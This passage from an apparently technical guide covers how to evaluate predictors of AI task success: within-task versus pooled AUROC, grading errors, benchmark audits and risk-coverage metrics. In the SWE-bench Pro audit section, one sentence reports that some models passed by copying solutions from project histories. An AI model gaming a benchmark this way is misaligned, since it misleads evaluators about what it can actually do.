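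The range from 0.84 to 0.93 comes from one collection and two budgets, so it isn't a general minimum for monitors. It applies to an operator who can leave hard tasks unsolved and use the tokens elsewhere, but not to one who has to solve a particular bug. A monitor can also wait longer than five turns. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* saved tokens, and it raised no alarms in the first 20 steps and learned from the agent's progress on tests.

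### The same result in mathematical reasoning

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) derived the same split for language models that write out their reasoning. Several papers had reported that a probe on a model's activations could predict, early in the reasoning, whether the final answer would be right, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95.

He first scored 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without reading the problem or the reasoning. Each answer's score was the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, and 92 percent of the problems had only one other attempt. This crude measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the range the papers had reported for probes.

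He then rebuilt one of the published probes, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each from a smaller model. The probe read the model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Its AUROC within individual problems, measured on the 22 that had enough successes and failures, was 0.496, with a 95 percent interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem AUROC stayed at chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens.

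The activations did contain some information about individual attempts. When Bulut removed each problem's average activation before training the probe, the within-problem AUROC reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of this signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

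Scoring each run by the success rate of the task's other runs can give a confusing within-task AUROC. If a task has nine successes and one failure, each success gets a score of 8/9 and the failure gets 9/9. The failure outranks every success, so the within-task AUROC is 0. This happens because the calculation leaves out the run being scored, and the correct reference for a predictor with no information about the run is still 0.5.

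Most test sets, like the ten-input example, have only one run per input, so they have no same-task pairs. An evaluator can instead compare the predictor with a baseline that uses only the question. Bulut did this for two small models. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, topic and basic text statistics, along with the model's identity, and had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the interval for the improvement, −0.05 to 0.17, was too wide to rule out a moderate benefit.

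### Estimating within-task AUROC

Only tasks with at least one success and one failure contribute to within-task AUROC, so the result applies to tasks that the system sometimes solves. Running each task more times increases the number of such tasks that can be included. If a system's success probability on a task is $q$, the chance of seeing both outcomes in $r$ runs is $1-q^r-(1-q)^r$. For $q=0.9$, this is 18 percent with two runs and 65 percent with ten.

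The formula above weights tasks by their number of pairs. A task with five successes and five failures has 25 pairs and counts almost three times as much as one with nine successes and one failure. Weighting all tasks equally measures discrimination for a typical task instead of a typical pair, and it makes the estimate depend more on tasks with a single failure. A report should state which weighting it uses.

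To plan a test, an evaluator can use the standard deviation of within-task AUROC for a predictor that guesses:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_u S_uF_u(S_u+F_u+1)/12}}{\sum_u S_uF_u}.$$

If a predictor does no better than chance within each task, the standard error of its mean within-task AUROC is 0.019 for 100 tasks with five successes and five failures each, so a result of 0.53 could be due to chance. For 100 tasks with nine successes and one failure each, the standard error is 0.032.

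### Why winning within every dataset isn't enough

AUROC can also be split by dataset instead of by task. When an evaluator pools several datasets, many pairs compare a success in one dataset with a failure in another, and a predictor can rank many of these pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to the easier dataset.

Pooling tasks can change which method appears best. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence scores on four sets of questions about audio and images, where accuracy ranged from about 40 percent to over 80 percent. On Gemini's answers, a score based on how much sampled answers differed had a pooled AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.612 for a score based on how closely the reasoning matched the audio and images. When they averaged the four separate AUROCs, the first score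 had 0.602 and the second had 0.610. They used this macro-average as their main result because it excludes comparisons between answers from different datasets.

A macro-average of per-dataset AUROCs suits an operator who ranks inputs only within each dataset. But an operator who applies one threshold to a mixture of datasets also compares inputs across them, and a method can have a higher AUROC than another on every dataset yet a lower one on the mixture.

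*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example with three datasets, each half successes and half failures. Method A ranks every success above every failure within each dataset, but scores everything in dataset 3 above everything in dataset 2, and everything in dataset 2 above everything in dataset 1. Method B has an AUROC of 0.71 on any mixture of the datasets.

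| Test set | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Equal mixture of any two | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Equal mixture of all three | 0.67 | 0.71 |

In the equal mixture of all three, one third of the pairs come from the same dataset, and A orders all of them correctly. The other two thirds compare different datasets, and A orders half of them correctly. A's AUROC is therefore $1/3+1/3=0.67$. A has the higher AUROC on every dataset and every pair of datasets, but the lower AUROC on the full mixture.

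Movahhedrad and colleagues tested whether such reversals happen in real data by comparing 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exams), CoQA (conversations about a text), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia). In the half of the data held out for confirmation, 239 of the 595 pairs of scores had the same winner on all four datasets. In 66 of those 239 pairs, that winner lost on some mixture of the datasets.

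One comparison was between sequence probability, which is the probability the model gave to its whole answer, and a measure of how much its sampled answers contradicted each other. Sequence probability had the higher AUROC on each of the four datasets, and its AUROC was 0.08 higher on an equal mixture of them. On an equal mixture of only GSM8K and TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.08 lower. A plausible reason is that a written-out mathematics solution is much longer than a trivia answer, so its total probability is lower whether or not it is correct. The model was about equally accurate on both datasets, so the lower probabilities on GSM8K would have been misleading.

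Replacing each score with its rank within its own dataset removed all 66 reversals. The ranks came from the other half of the data, and the order within each dataset stayed the same. This method requires knowing which dataset an input resembles, and it discards any information in the scores about which dataset is easier. An operator who needs that information should instead recalibrate the scores separately for each dataset.

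The count of 66 includes reversals on any possible mixture, even one that no operator would encounter, so it doesn't estimate how often rankings reverse in use. It also depends on how the evaluator grades the answers. Movahhedrad and colleagues had found 62 such reversals in the half of the data they examined first, but only 13 held up in the other half under all three of their definitions of a correct answer. In a separate test on distorted photographs, 15 comparisons had the same winner in each of four families of distortion, and all 15 kept that winner on every mixture.

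### Choosing the AUROC that fits the decision

An operator can use information about a question's difficulty and information about an answer's correctness at different points. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how certain five language models were about each token as they answered mathematics and science questions. For every model, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Information about difficulty appeared early in the answer, and the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. They used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate and late certainty to weight the votes among them. This method was 79.5 percent accurate, compared with 78.7 percent for a simple majority vote over 256 answers, and used 82 percent fewer tokens.

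Pooled AUROC is the right measure for a predictor that an operator will use to choose which tasks a system should attempt. It should be computed on a mixture of tasks like the one expected in use. Differences in difficulty between tasks are useful for this choice, so the score should reflect how well the predictor detects them.

Within-task AUROC is the relevant measure when predictions are used to judge a run in progress or to choose among several answers to the same question. It should be reported with the number of tasks that had both successes and failures, and the prediction at each checkpoint should use only information available by then.

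Both decisions also call for a table with one row per task, or one per dataset or repository if there are too many tasks to list. Each row should give the numbers of successes and failures, the mean prediction, and the AUROC if both outcomes occurred. An operator who expects a different mix of tasks can then see where the predictor is weak. To recompute the pooled AUROC for that mix, the operator also needs the individual scores, because the rows don't include comparisons between tasks.

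## How random outputs and grading errors limit the best possible score

Even a predictor with complete information about an input before the run could score poorly, because the system may succeed on one run and fail on the next, or because the grader may record the wrong label, for instance when a test rejects a program that works. Evaluators have to distinguish these two causes. Repeated runs can measure how much the system's results vary, but they often don't reveal grading errors, because a faulty answer key produces the same error every time.

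### The limit from random outcomes

Let $s$ be an input's success probability. As the proof for the Brier score showed, a predictor that reports $s$ exactly still has an expected squared error of $s(1-s)$. The lowest expected Brier score on a test set is therefore the average of this quantity over the inputs:

$$BS_{\min}=\operatorname{mean}\big[s(1-s)\big].$$

An input with $s=0.5$ contributes 0.25 to the average, one with $s=0.9$ contributes 0.09, and one on which the system always succeeds or always fails contributes 0. If $s$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the minimum average is $\int_0^1 s(1-s)\,ds = 1/2-1/3 = 1/6$, or 0.167.

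A constant prediction of the base rate $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which equals the lowest achievable score plus the variance of $s$, the success probability on each input. The highest possible Brier skill score is therefore the variance of $s$ divided by $q(1-q)$. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this maximum is $(1/12)/(1/4)$, or one third, so a skill score of 0.30 would be close to the best possible. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a paper on testing models that write code, uses the same ratio, called the intraclass correlation, to measure how similar the runs of one problem are.

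AUROC has a limit too. Take two inputs with success probabilities $s$ and $s'$, where $s$ is larger. A perfect predictor ranks the first input higher. This is the right order with probability $s(1-s')$, when only the first succeeds, and the wrong order with probability $s'(1-s)$. The difference between the two is $s-s'$. Averaging over random pairs, of which a share $2q(1-q)$ have one success and one failure, gives

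$$AUROC_{\max}=\frac12+\frac{\operatorname{mean}|s-s'|}{4q(1-q)}.$$

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives an expression for the gap between a predictor's AUROC and the best possible AUROC, which leads to the same result. Two numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the best possible AUROC for uniformly distributed probabilities is $1/2+1/3$, or 0.833, as in the earlier table.

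Both limits assume a predictor that forecasts the label of a single run before the run starts. A predictor that reads the finished answer can do better, because the answer may show that this particular run went wrong.

The best possible score depends heavily on the system and the tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs, with ten repetitions of each setup, and found that a gain of three percentage points on a single repetition could be pure chance. Results can vary even with random sampling turned off. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. The agents still often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and changes in server load can alter an output.

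Some agents are much more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes five runs of OpenAI's Astra on each of 50 tasks. The agent got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four of the five runs on two tasks, and in no runs on the other six. The estimated minimum Brier score is 0.008, compared with 0.112 for always predicting the base rate.

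### A perfect predictor with an imperfect grader

Now suppose that chance in the system plays no part. The system's true accuracy is 90 percent, and the predictor knows exactly which runs succeed. The grader gives the wrong label to a random 5 percent of runs. Out of 1,000 runs, the grader records:

| | Graded as success | Graded as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 900 real successes | 855 | 45 |
| 100 real failures | 5 | 95 |

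Almost a third of the recorded failures are really successes. The predictor gives them high scores, and the evaluator counts this against it.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out the effect on AUROC when grading errors are independent of the predictor's scores. Let $a$ be the share of recorded successes that are real and $b$ the share of recorded failures that are real. Their formula simplifies to

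$$AUROC_{\text{measured}}=\frac12+(a+b-1)\left(AUROC_{\text{true}}-\frac12\right).$$

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proved an equivalent relation for models trained on faulty labels. In the example, $a=855/860=0.994$ and $b=95/140=0.679$, so the perfect predictor's measured AUROC is $0.5+0.673\times0.5$, or about 0.84.

The same 5 percent grading error rate limits the best possible score more when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer real failures and more correct answers misgraded as failures.

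| True accuracy | Recorded failures that are real | Measured AUROC of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 68% | 0.84 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 16% | 0.58 |

An evaluator who compared two systems with this grader could conclude that the stronger one fails less predictably, even if both were perfectly predictable.

Grading errors also limit how low measured selective risk can go. If an operator accepts only correct answers, the grader still marks 5 percent of them wrong. With a true selective risk of $r$ and a grader error rate of $e$, the expected measured risk is $e+(1-2e)r$, which can't be lower than 5 percent here. A small accepted set may contain fewer recorded errors by luck, but no one could use this grader to show that a predictor keeps errors below 1 percent.

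The effect of grading errors depends on their direction. Suppose the grader passes every correct answer but also half of the wrong ones. The perfect predictor's AUROC is then 0.97, which gives little sign of a problem, but the measured error rate of any accepted set is half the true rate. A lenient grader can therefore make a dangerous predictor look safe. When wrong answers do harm, this is worse than making a good predictor look bad, as a strict grader does.

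Randomness and grading errors can also occur together. If the grader flips labels at random with probability $e$, the minimum Brier score becomes

$$e(1-e)+(1-2e)^2\operatorname{mean}\big[s(1-s)\big].$$

If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and grading errors flip 5 percent of the labels at random, the best possible Brier score rises from 0.167 to 0.183, and the best possible AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.80.

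### Estimating the limit from repeated runs

If a system succeeds on an input with probability $s$, two runs on that input have different outcomes with probability $2s(1-s)$. The minimum Brier score is therefore half the rate at which two runs have different outcomes. If a system runs twice on each of 1,000 inputs and the outcomes differ on 240 of them, the estimated minimum is 0.12, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.107 to 0.133.

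With $R$ runs per input and an observed success rate $\hat s$ for each, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* gives the unbiased estimate

$$\operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat s(1-\hat s)\right].$$

The factor $R/(R-1)$ is necessary because a few runs make an input look more consistent than it is. An input with $s=0.5$ has the same outcome in both of two runs half the time, and then seems to involve no randomness. If $s$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average estimate without the factor would be 0.083 with two runs and 0.133 with five, instead of 0.167. The same correction is needed to convert the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues report into a minimum Brier score. They average $(2\hat s-1)^2$ over tasks with five runs each, so a consistency of 0.6 corresponds to a minimum Brier score of $\tfrac{5}{16}(1-0.6)=0.125$.

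A stable overall success rate doesn't show that the limit is low. Even if all 500 tasks in a benchmark were coin flips, the success rate would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points between repetitions.

The AUROC limit is harder to estimate because it has no equally simple correction. An evaluator could score each run by its task's observed success rate, but that rate includes the run being scored, which makes the estimated limit too high. Scoring each run by the success rate of the task's other runs makes the estimate too low, because a few runs don't estimate $s$ precisely. The table shows the expected results for two imaginary test sets with many inputs.

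| Method | Every input has $s=0.5$ | $s$ spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| True limit | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Two runs, scored by their own success rate | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ten runs, scored by their own success rate | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| One run, scored by one other run | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One run, scored by nine other runs | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With two runs, the first method makes a set of coin flips look highly predictable. An evaluator can report the results of both methods as a rough range for the limit and add runs until they are close together. Bulut's difficulty measure for DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.873, but it mostly used one other attempt per problem. On his second dataset, with 255 other attempts per problem, the same measure reached 0.981. The two datasets also differ in models and problems, so the number of attempts explains only part of the increase, but 0.873 was probably well below the true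 limit.

### Measuring the grader's errors

An evaluator can separate the effects of random outputs and grading errors by grading the same output twice, since any disagreement then comes from the grading. If two graders each make independent errors at rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of outputs, so a disagreement rate of 9.5 percent implies an error rate of 5 percent. The evaluator can then use the formula for the combined minimum to calculate the part due to the system. If repeated runs with fresh grading give a minimum of 0.183, removing the effect of a 5 percent grading error rate leaves $(0.183-0.0475)/0.81$, or about 0.167.

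Double grading misses errors that both graders make. Asking the same model judge twice measures only its inconsistency, and two people who use the same wrong answer key will agree. Double grading therefore usually underestimates the error rate.

Auditing a subset can reveal shared errors if the auditors check the answer key or the tests as well as the grade. The evaluator draws random samples of recorded successes and recorded failures, has careful reviewers regrade them, and estimates $a$ and $b$. If the grading errors don't depend on the predictor's scores, the evaluator can then solve the AUROC formula for the true AUROC. With the $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example, a measured AUROC of 0.75 implies a true AUROC of $0.5+0.25/0.673$, or 0.87. An audit of 100 recorded failures would estimate $b$ only to within about 9 percentage points, so the corrected AUROC needs a wide interval.

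The sample of grades to recheck has to be random. If evaluators recheck only the failures where the predictor was confident of success, because these look most suspicious, they will correct only the errors that count against the predictor. This will raise its score even if the grader makes as many mistakes in its favor.

### Two recent audits

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, found 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made in February 2026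 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

The problems cause errors in both directions. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task never mentions, while others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, had separately audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. That is compatible with OpenAI's figure, since a task with weak tests is broken but solvable.

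A broken task doesn't produce a wrong label on every run. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so if 30 percent are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some passes may not reflect real problem-solving. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

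Broken tasks could account for most of the remaining failures, which is a more serious problem for a success predictor. If a task requires a function name that its description doesn't state, the AI system may fail on every run, and the failure would look perfectly predictable. A predictor could then get a high AUROC by recognising vague task descriptions with hidden requirements. This would be of little use to an operator whose own tasks have no hidden requirements.

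Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, found a large error in a model judge. Ten language models answered questions in six languages and then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. On MMMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 0.523 when the grader checked the chosen option against the answer key (exact match) and 0.658 when a model judged the whole response. The choice of grader also affected comparisons between languages. Accuracy was 0.198 higher on English questions than on Hindi ones with exact match, but only 0.038 higher with the model judge.

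The researchers audited a random sample of responses without knowing which model had written them, how confident it was or what the judge had decided. On MMMLU, the judge had accepted 66.0 percent of the sampled responses, while the reviewers accepted 37.9 percent. The judge had accepted nearly half of the responses that the reviewers considered wrong. These figures give an $a$ of about 0.55 and a $b$ of about 0.96. If the judge's errors were independent of the predictions, even a perfect predictor would have had a measured AUROC of only about 0.76 with the judge's labels.

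Exact match was also imperfect. It agreed with the reviewers on the chosen option in 98.1 percent of cases but on overall correctness in only 85.6 percent, mainly because the reviewers rejected responses that chose the right option but explained it wrongly. The reviewers also found major defects in 38 of 144 audited question versions, mostly mistranslated or corrupted answer options, and exact match counts a model's response to such a question as an ordinary error. On the two sets of open-ended questions, the same judge was too strict by 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points. Yeom and colleagues had only one reviewer per response, so these differences include reviewers' mistakes.

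Better labels can noticeably change a predictor's score. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with those on the 26 left after removing 24 with known errors. The agents' confidence scores were better almost everywhere on the clean tasks, and calibration improved most. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But accuracy also rose, so an improvement in the Brier score may be partly due to the higher success rate.

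### When grading errors raise the score

The AUROC formula assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the predictor's scores. If both depend on the same feature of an answer, a useless predictor can get a good AUROC.

Suppose a system gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 60 percent of each are correct. A predictor gives every short answer the same high score and every long answer the same low score, so its true AUROC is 0.50. The grader's only error is to mark one in three of the correct long answers as wrong. The recorded successes are then 300 short and 200 long answers, and the recorded failures are 200 short and 300 long. The predictor's measured AUROC is 0.60, although its scores contain no information about correctness. A predictor that gave long answers the higher score would get 0.40.

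Santilli and colleagues found this effect in real evaluations. They tested eight confidence scores on four models and four question sets, grading the answers in seven ways. One common grader, ROUGE-L F1, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so it penalizes a correct answer for extra words. Sequence probability, a common confidence score, also falls with every added word. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor under graders that measured word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when models judged the answers.

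Santilli and colleagues collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. Model judges agreed best with the human ratings. Wording-based graders often did badly and were very sensitive to the cutoff for a correct answer. The researchers therefore recommend using model judges after checking them against human ratings. The results on MMMLU show why this check has to be repeated for each benchmark. A judge can also make the same errors as the predictor, particularly if the same model does both jobs. A predictor trained on a grader's labels may learn the grader's biases as well as the system's weaknesses.

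Random errors lower every predictor's AUROC by the same proportion, so with enough data they leave the ranking of predictors intact. Correlated errors can change the ranking, and no single correction factor will fix that. An evaluator can look for correlated errors in the audited sample by comparing the grader's error rates for high and low predictions, for long and short answers, and across languages. If the rates differ much, it is better to compute the predictor's score directly from the reviewers' labels, even though the smaller sample makes the score less precise.

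### Reporting a score relative to the limit

Once the evaluator has an estimate of the minimum Brier score, the useful comparison is how much of the possible improvement over a constant prediction the predictor achieved:

$$\frac{q(1-q)-BS}{q(1-q)-BS_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the base rate is 0.6, two runs of the system disagree on 24 percent of the inputs, and the predictor's Brier score is 0.18. Always predicting 0.6 would score 0.24, and the best possible score is 0.12, half the disagreement rate. The predictor therefore achieved half of the possible improvement, although its ordinary skill score is only 0.25. The equivalent fraction for AUROC is $AUROC-0.5$ divided by $AUROC_{\max}-0.5$.

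This share should appear next to the raw score and the estimated limit, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both. If the inputs hardly differ in difficulty, the denominator is close to zero and the share can take almost any value, including one above 100 percent.

This kind of reporting could give developers an excuse if nobody has measured the randomness, because they could call any failure that their predictor missed "random". Repeated runs give an estimate of the randomness that doesn't depend on the predictor, so the estimate can refute the excuse as well as support it. On the tasks in *cua-speedrun*, chance accounts for only about 0.008 of the Brier score, so it could not explain most of a predictor's score of 0.10.

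Failures are random only relative to what the predictor can observe, and a different predictor may observe more. In three of the 22 problems that Bulut studied in detail, a probe trained on that problem alone could tell failing attempts from successful ones after four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. No predictor could have told these attempts apart from the question alone, because attempts at the same problem share the same question. A high minimum score therefore shows only that better predictions from the prompt won't help much. The failures are still just as harmful, so the operator should instead check the outputs or make the system more consistent.

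## Measuring selective risk: error rates on the accepted inputs

An operator who rejects doubtful inputs needs to know how many inputs the system will still handle, and how many of those answers will be wrong. Neither the Brier score nor AUROC provides these numbers. Take $n$ test inputs with predictions $p_i$ and success labels $y_i$. If $m(t)$ of them have a prediction of at least $t$, a threshold of $t$ gives

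$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{m(t)}{n},\qquad \text{selective risk}(t)=\frac{1}{m(t)}\sum_{i:\,p_i\ge t}(1-y_i).$$

Selective risk is undefined at a threshold that rejects everything.

### The risk-coverage curve

An evaluator can plot selective risk against coverage by sorting the inputs from the highest prediction to the lowest and lowering the threshold past one input at a time. The ten inputs from the first section give this curve:

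| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers among those accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The risk fluctuates as coverage increases. It is 0 at 20 percent coverage, jumps to 33 percent when the operator accepts input 3, and falls to 17 percent after three successes. An operator who lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.60 therefore gets twice as many answers at half the error rate.

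If every prediction equalled the input's true success probability, the expected risk could not fall as coverage grew, because each newly accepted input would be at least as likely to fail as the ones before it. If the measured risk does fall, the cause is chance or a poor ranking, and ten inputs are too few to tell which. The curve is always least reliable at its left end, where coverage is lowest. In a test of 1,000 inputs, 2 percent coverage means 20 inputs, and one more failure among them raises the measured risk by five percentage points.

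The accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information as the risk-coverage curve, but it plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share of inputs rejected. The point with 60 percent coverage and 17 percent risk becomes 40 percent rejection and 83 percent accuracy.

Tied predictions can distort either curve. A constant prediction of 0.6 doesn't rank the ten inputs, but a program that sorts them will still put them in some order. If it happened to keep the table's order, the constant predictor would get the same curve as the real one. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, avoids this by using the expected risk under a random ordering of the tied inputs. The constant predictor then has a risk of 40 percent at every coverage.

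### Coverage at a fixed error tolerance

Many operators start with a limit on the error rate and want to know what share of the work they can automate within it. That share is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within the limit, which PredictaBoard calls the non-rejection rate or predictably valid region. For the ten inputs, it is 60 percent when the limit is 20 percent, and 20 percent when the limit is 10 percent.

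This number can be very sensitive to the tolerance. In the example, raising the tolerance from 16 to 17 percent triples the coverage, from 20 to 60 percent, so it is better to report results for several tolerances than for one. The result also depends on how the evaluator searches for the threshold. With a 20 percent limit, an evaluator who started with the strictest threshold and stopped at the first violation would stop at 20 percent coverage and miss the acceptable point at 60 percent.

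Coverage read from a test set in this way is probably too optimistic, because the evaluator picks the threshold after seeing which inputs failed. With one error in six accepted answers, the true error rate could also be anywhere from about 0.4 to 64 percent. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which predicts errors in identifying molecules, instead reports coverage at thresholds chosen with a statistical guarantee and checks the actual error rate on separate data.

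### Summarising the curve as an area

Researchers who compare many predictors often want one number for the whole curve. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Let $E_k$ be the number of failures among the $k$ inputs with the highest predictions. Then

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k},$$

the average of the selective risks in the table. On the ten inputs it is 0.222, and lower is better. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is one minus this, or 0.778.

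Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because an operator who accepts everything also accepts the failures. If the predictor had ranked the six successes first, the AURC for the ten inputs would be 0.113. Excess AURC is the AURC minus this minimum, and it is 0.109 for the actual predictor.

Subtracting the AURC of the best possible ranking doesn't make systems of different accuracy comparable. In a large test set, a random ranking for a system with accuracy $a$ has an excess AURC of $-a\ln a$. This is 0.31 at 60 percent accuracy and 0.09 at 90 percent, although the two rankings are equally uninformative.

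The prediction rejection ratio deals with this by placing the predictor on a scale from a random ranking to a perfect one:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{predictor}}}{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{perfect}}},$$

where each $A$ is the area under the corresponding curve. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, so the ratio in the example is $(0.400-0.222)/(0.400-0.113)=0.62$. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes the same kind of rescaling, proposed because raw areas depend on the dataset and the model.

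AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, changes what the curve measures. Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers accepted as a share of all inputs, not only the accepted ones. At 30 percent coverage, the example has a selective risk of 33 percent but a generalized risk of 10 percent, because one input in ten is both accepted and wrong. This curve can never fall as coverage grows. With straight lines between its points and $E_0=0$, the area is

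$$\text{AUGRC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_{k-1}+E_k}{2n}.$$

This area is 0.13 on the ten inputs, which means that an operator who chose the coverage at random would let through a wrong answer on 13 percent of all inputs, on average. The prediction rejection ratio equals exactly $2\,\text{AUROC}-1$, or 0.58 in the example, if it is computed from this area instead of AURC, so a report should state which curve the ratio comes from.

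AURC also has several versions. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines from coverage $1/n$ to 1 and divides the area under them by the width of that range, which would give 0.224 on the ten inputs instead of 0.222. The paper warns against pooling the folds of a cross-validation into one curve. Each fold has its own recalibration, so equal predictions from different folds may not mean the same thing, and the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average over folds.

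### How much a confident failure counts

AURC and AUGRC weight each failure differently. A failure at rank $r$ adds one error at every coverage from $r/n$ upward. It therefore adds $\frac1n\left(\frac1r+\frac1{r+1}+\dots+\frac1n\right)$ to AURC and $\frac{n-r+1/2}{n^2}$ to AUGRC.

| Rank of the failure | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
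| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.222 | 0.130 |

The confident failure on input 3 accounts for well over half of each area, but it outweighs the other failures by more in AURC than in AUGRC. This difference grows with the number of test inputs. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, showed that AURC is an error rate that weights each error by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of inputs with a lower prediction. In AUGRC the weight is $G$.

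| Share of inputs with a lower prediction | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AURC gives a failure near the top of the ranking almost seven times as much weight as one in the middle, while AUGRC gives it about twice as much.

### The argument for AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC because they consider this weighting a mistake. They accept that selective risk is the right measure at a fixed threshold, where a patient, for instance, can use it to judge how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. But they argue that it shouldn't be averaged over thresholds, because at each one it ignores the inputs that the operator rejects. They would instead compare whole methods by the number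 of accepted wrong answers as a fraction of all inputs, including the rejected ones.

They set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should depend on both the system's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.
- Improving either one while the other stays the same should always improve the score.
- The ranking part should have a simple interpretation, as AUROC does.
- It should work with any confidence score, including scores that aren't probabilities.
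- It should work with other kinds of error than right or wrong.

AUROC fails the first requirement because it does not measure accuracy. The Brier score fails the second because poor calibration can worsen the score even when accuracy and ranking improve. According to Traub and colleagues, AURC fails the second and third, and only AUGRC meets all five.

Their main result is an identity that links AUGRC to AUROC and the accuracy $a$:

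$$\text{AUGRC}=a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

AUGRC can be checked by counting. Each failure contributes the number of inputs ranked below it, plus one half, divided by $n^2$. On the ten inputs, failures outrank successes in 5 of the 24 success-failure pairs, which adds 5. The 6 pairs of failures, plus one half for each of the 4 failures, add $4^2/2=8$. The total is 13, and dividing by $10^2$ gives 0.13. AUGRC is half the probability that two inputs drawn at random with replacement are either both failures or a failure ranked above a success.

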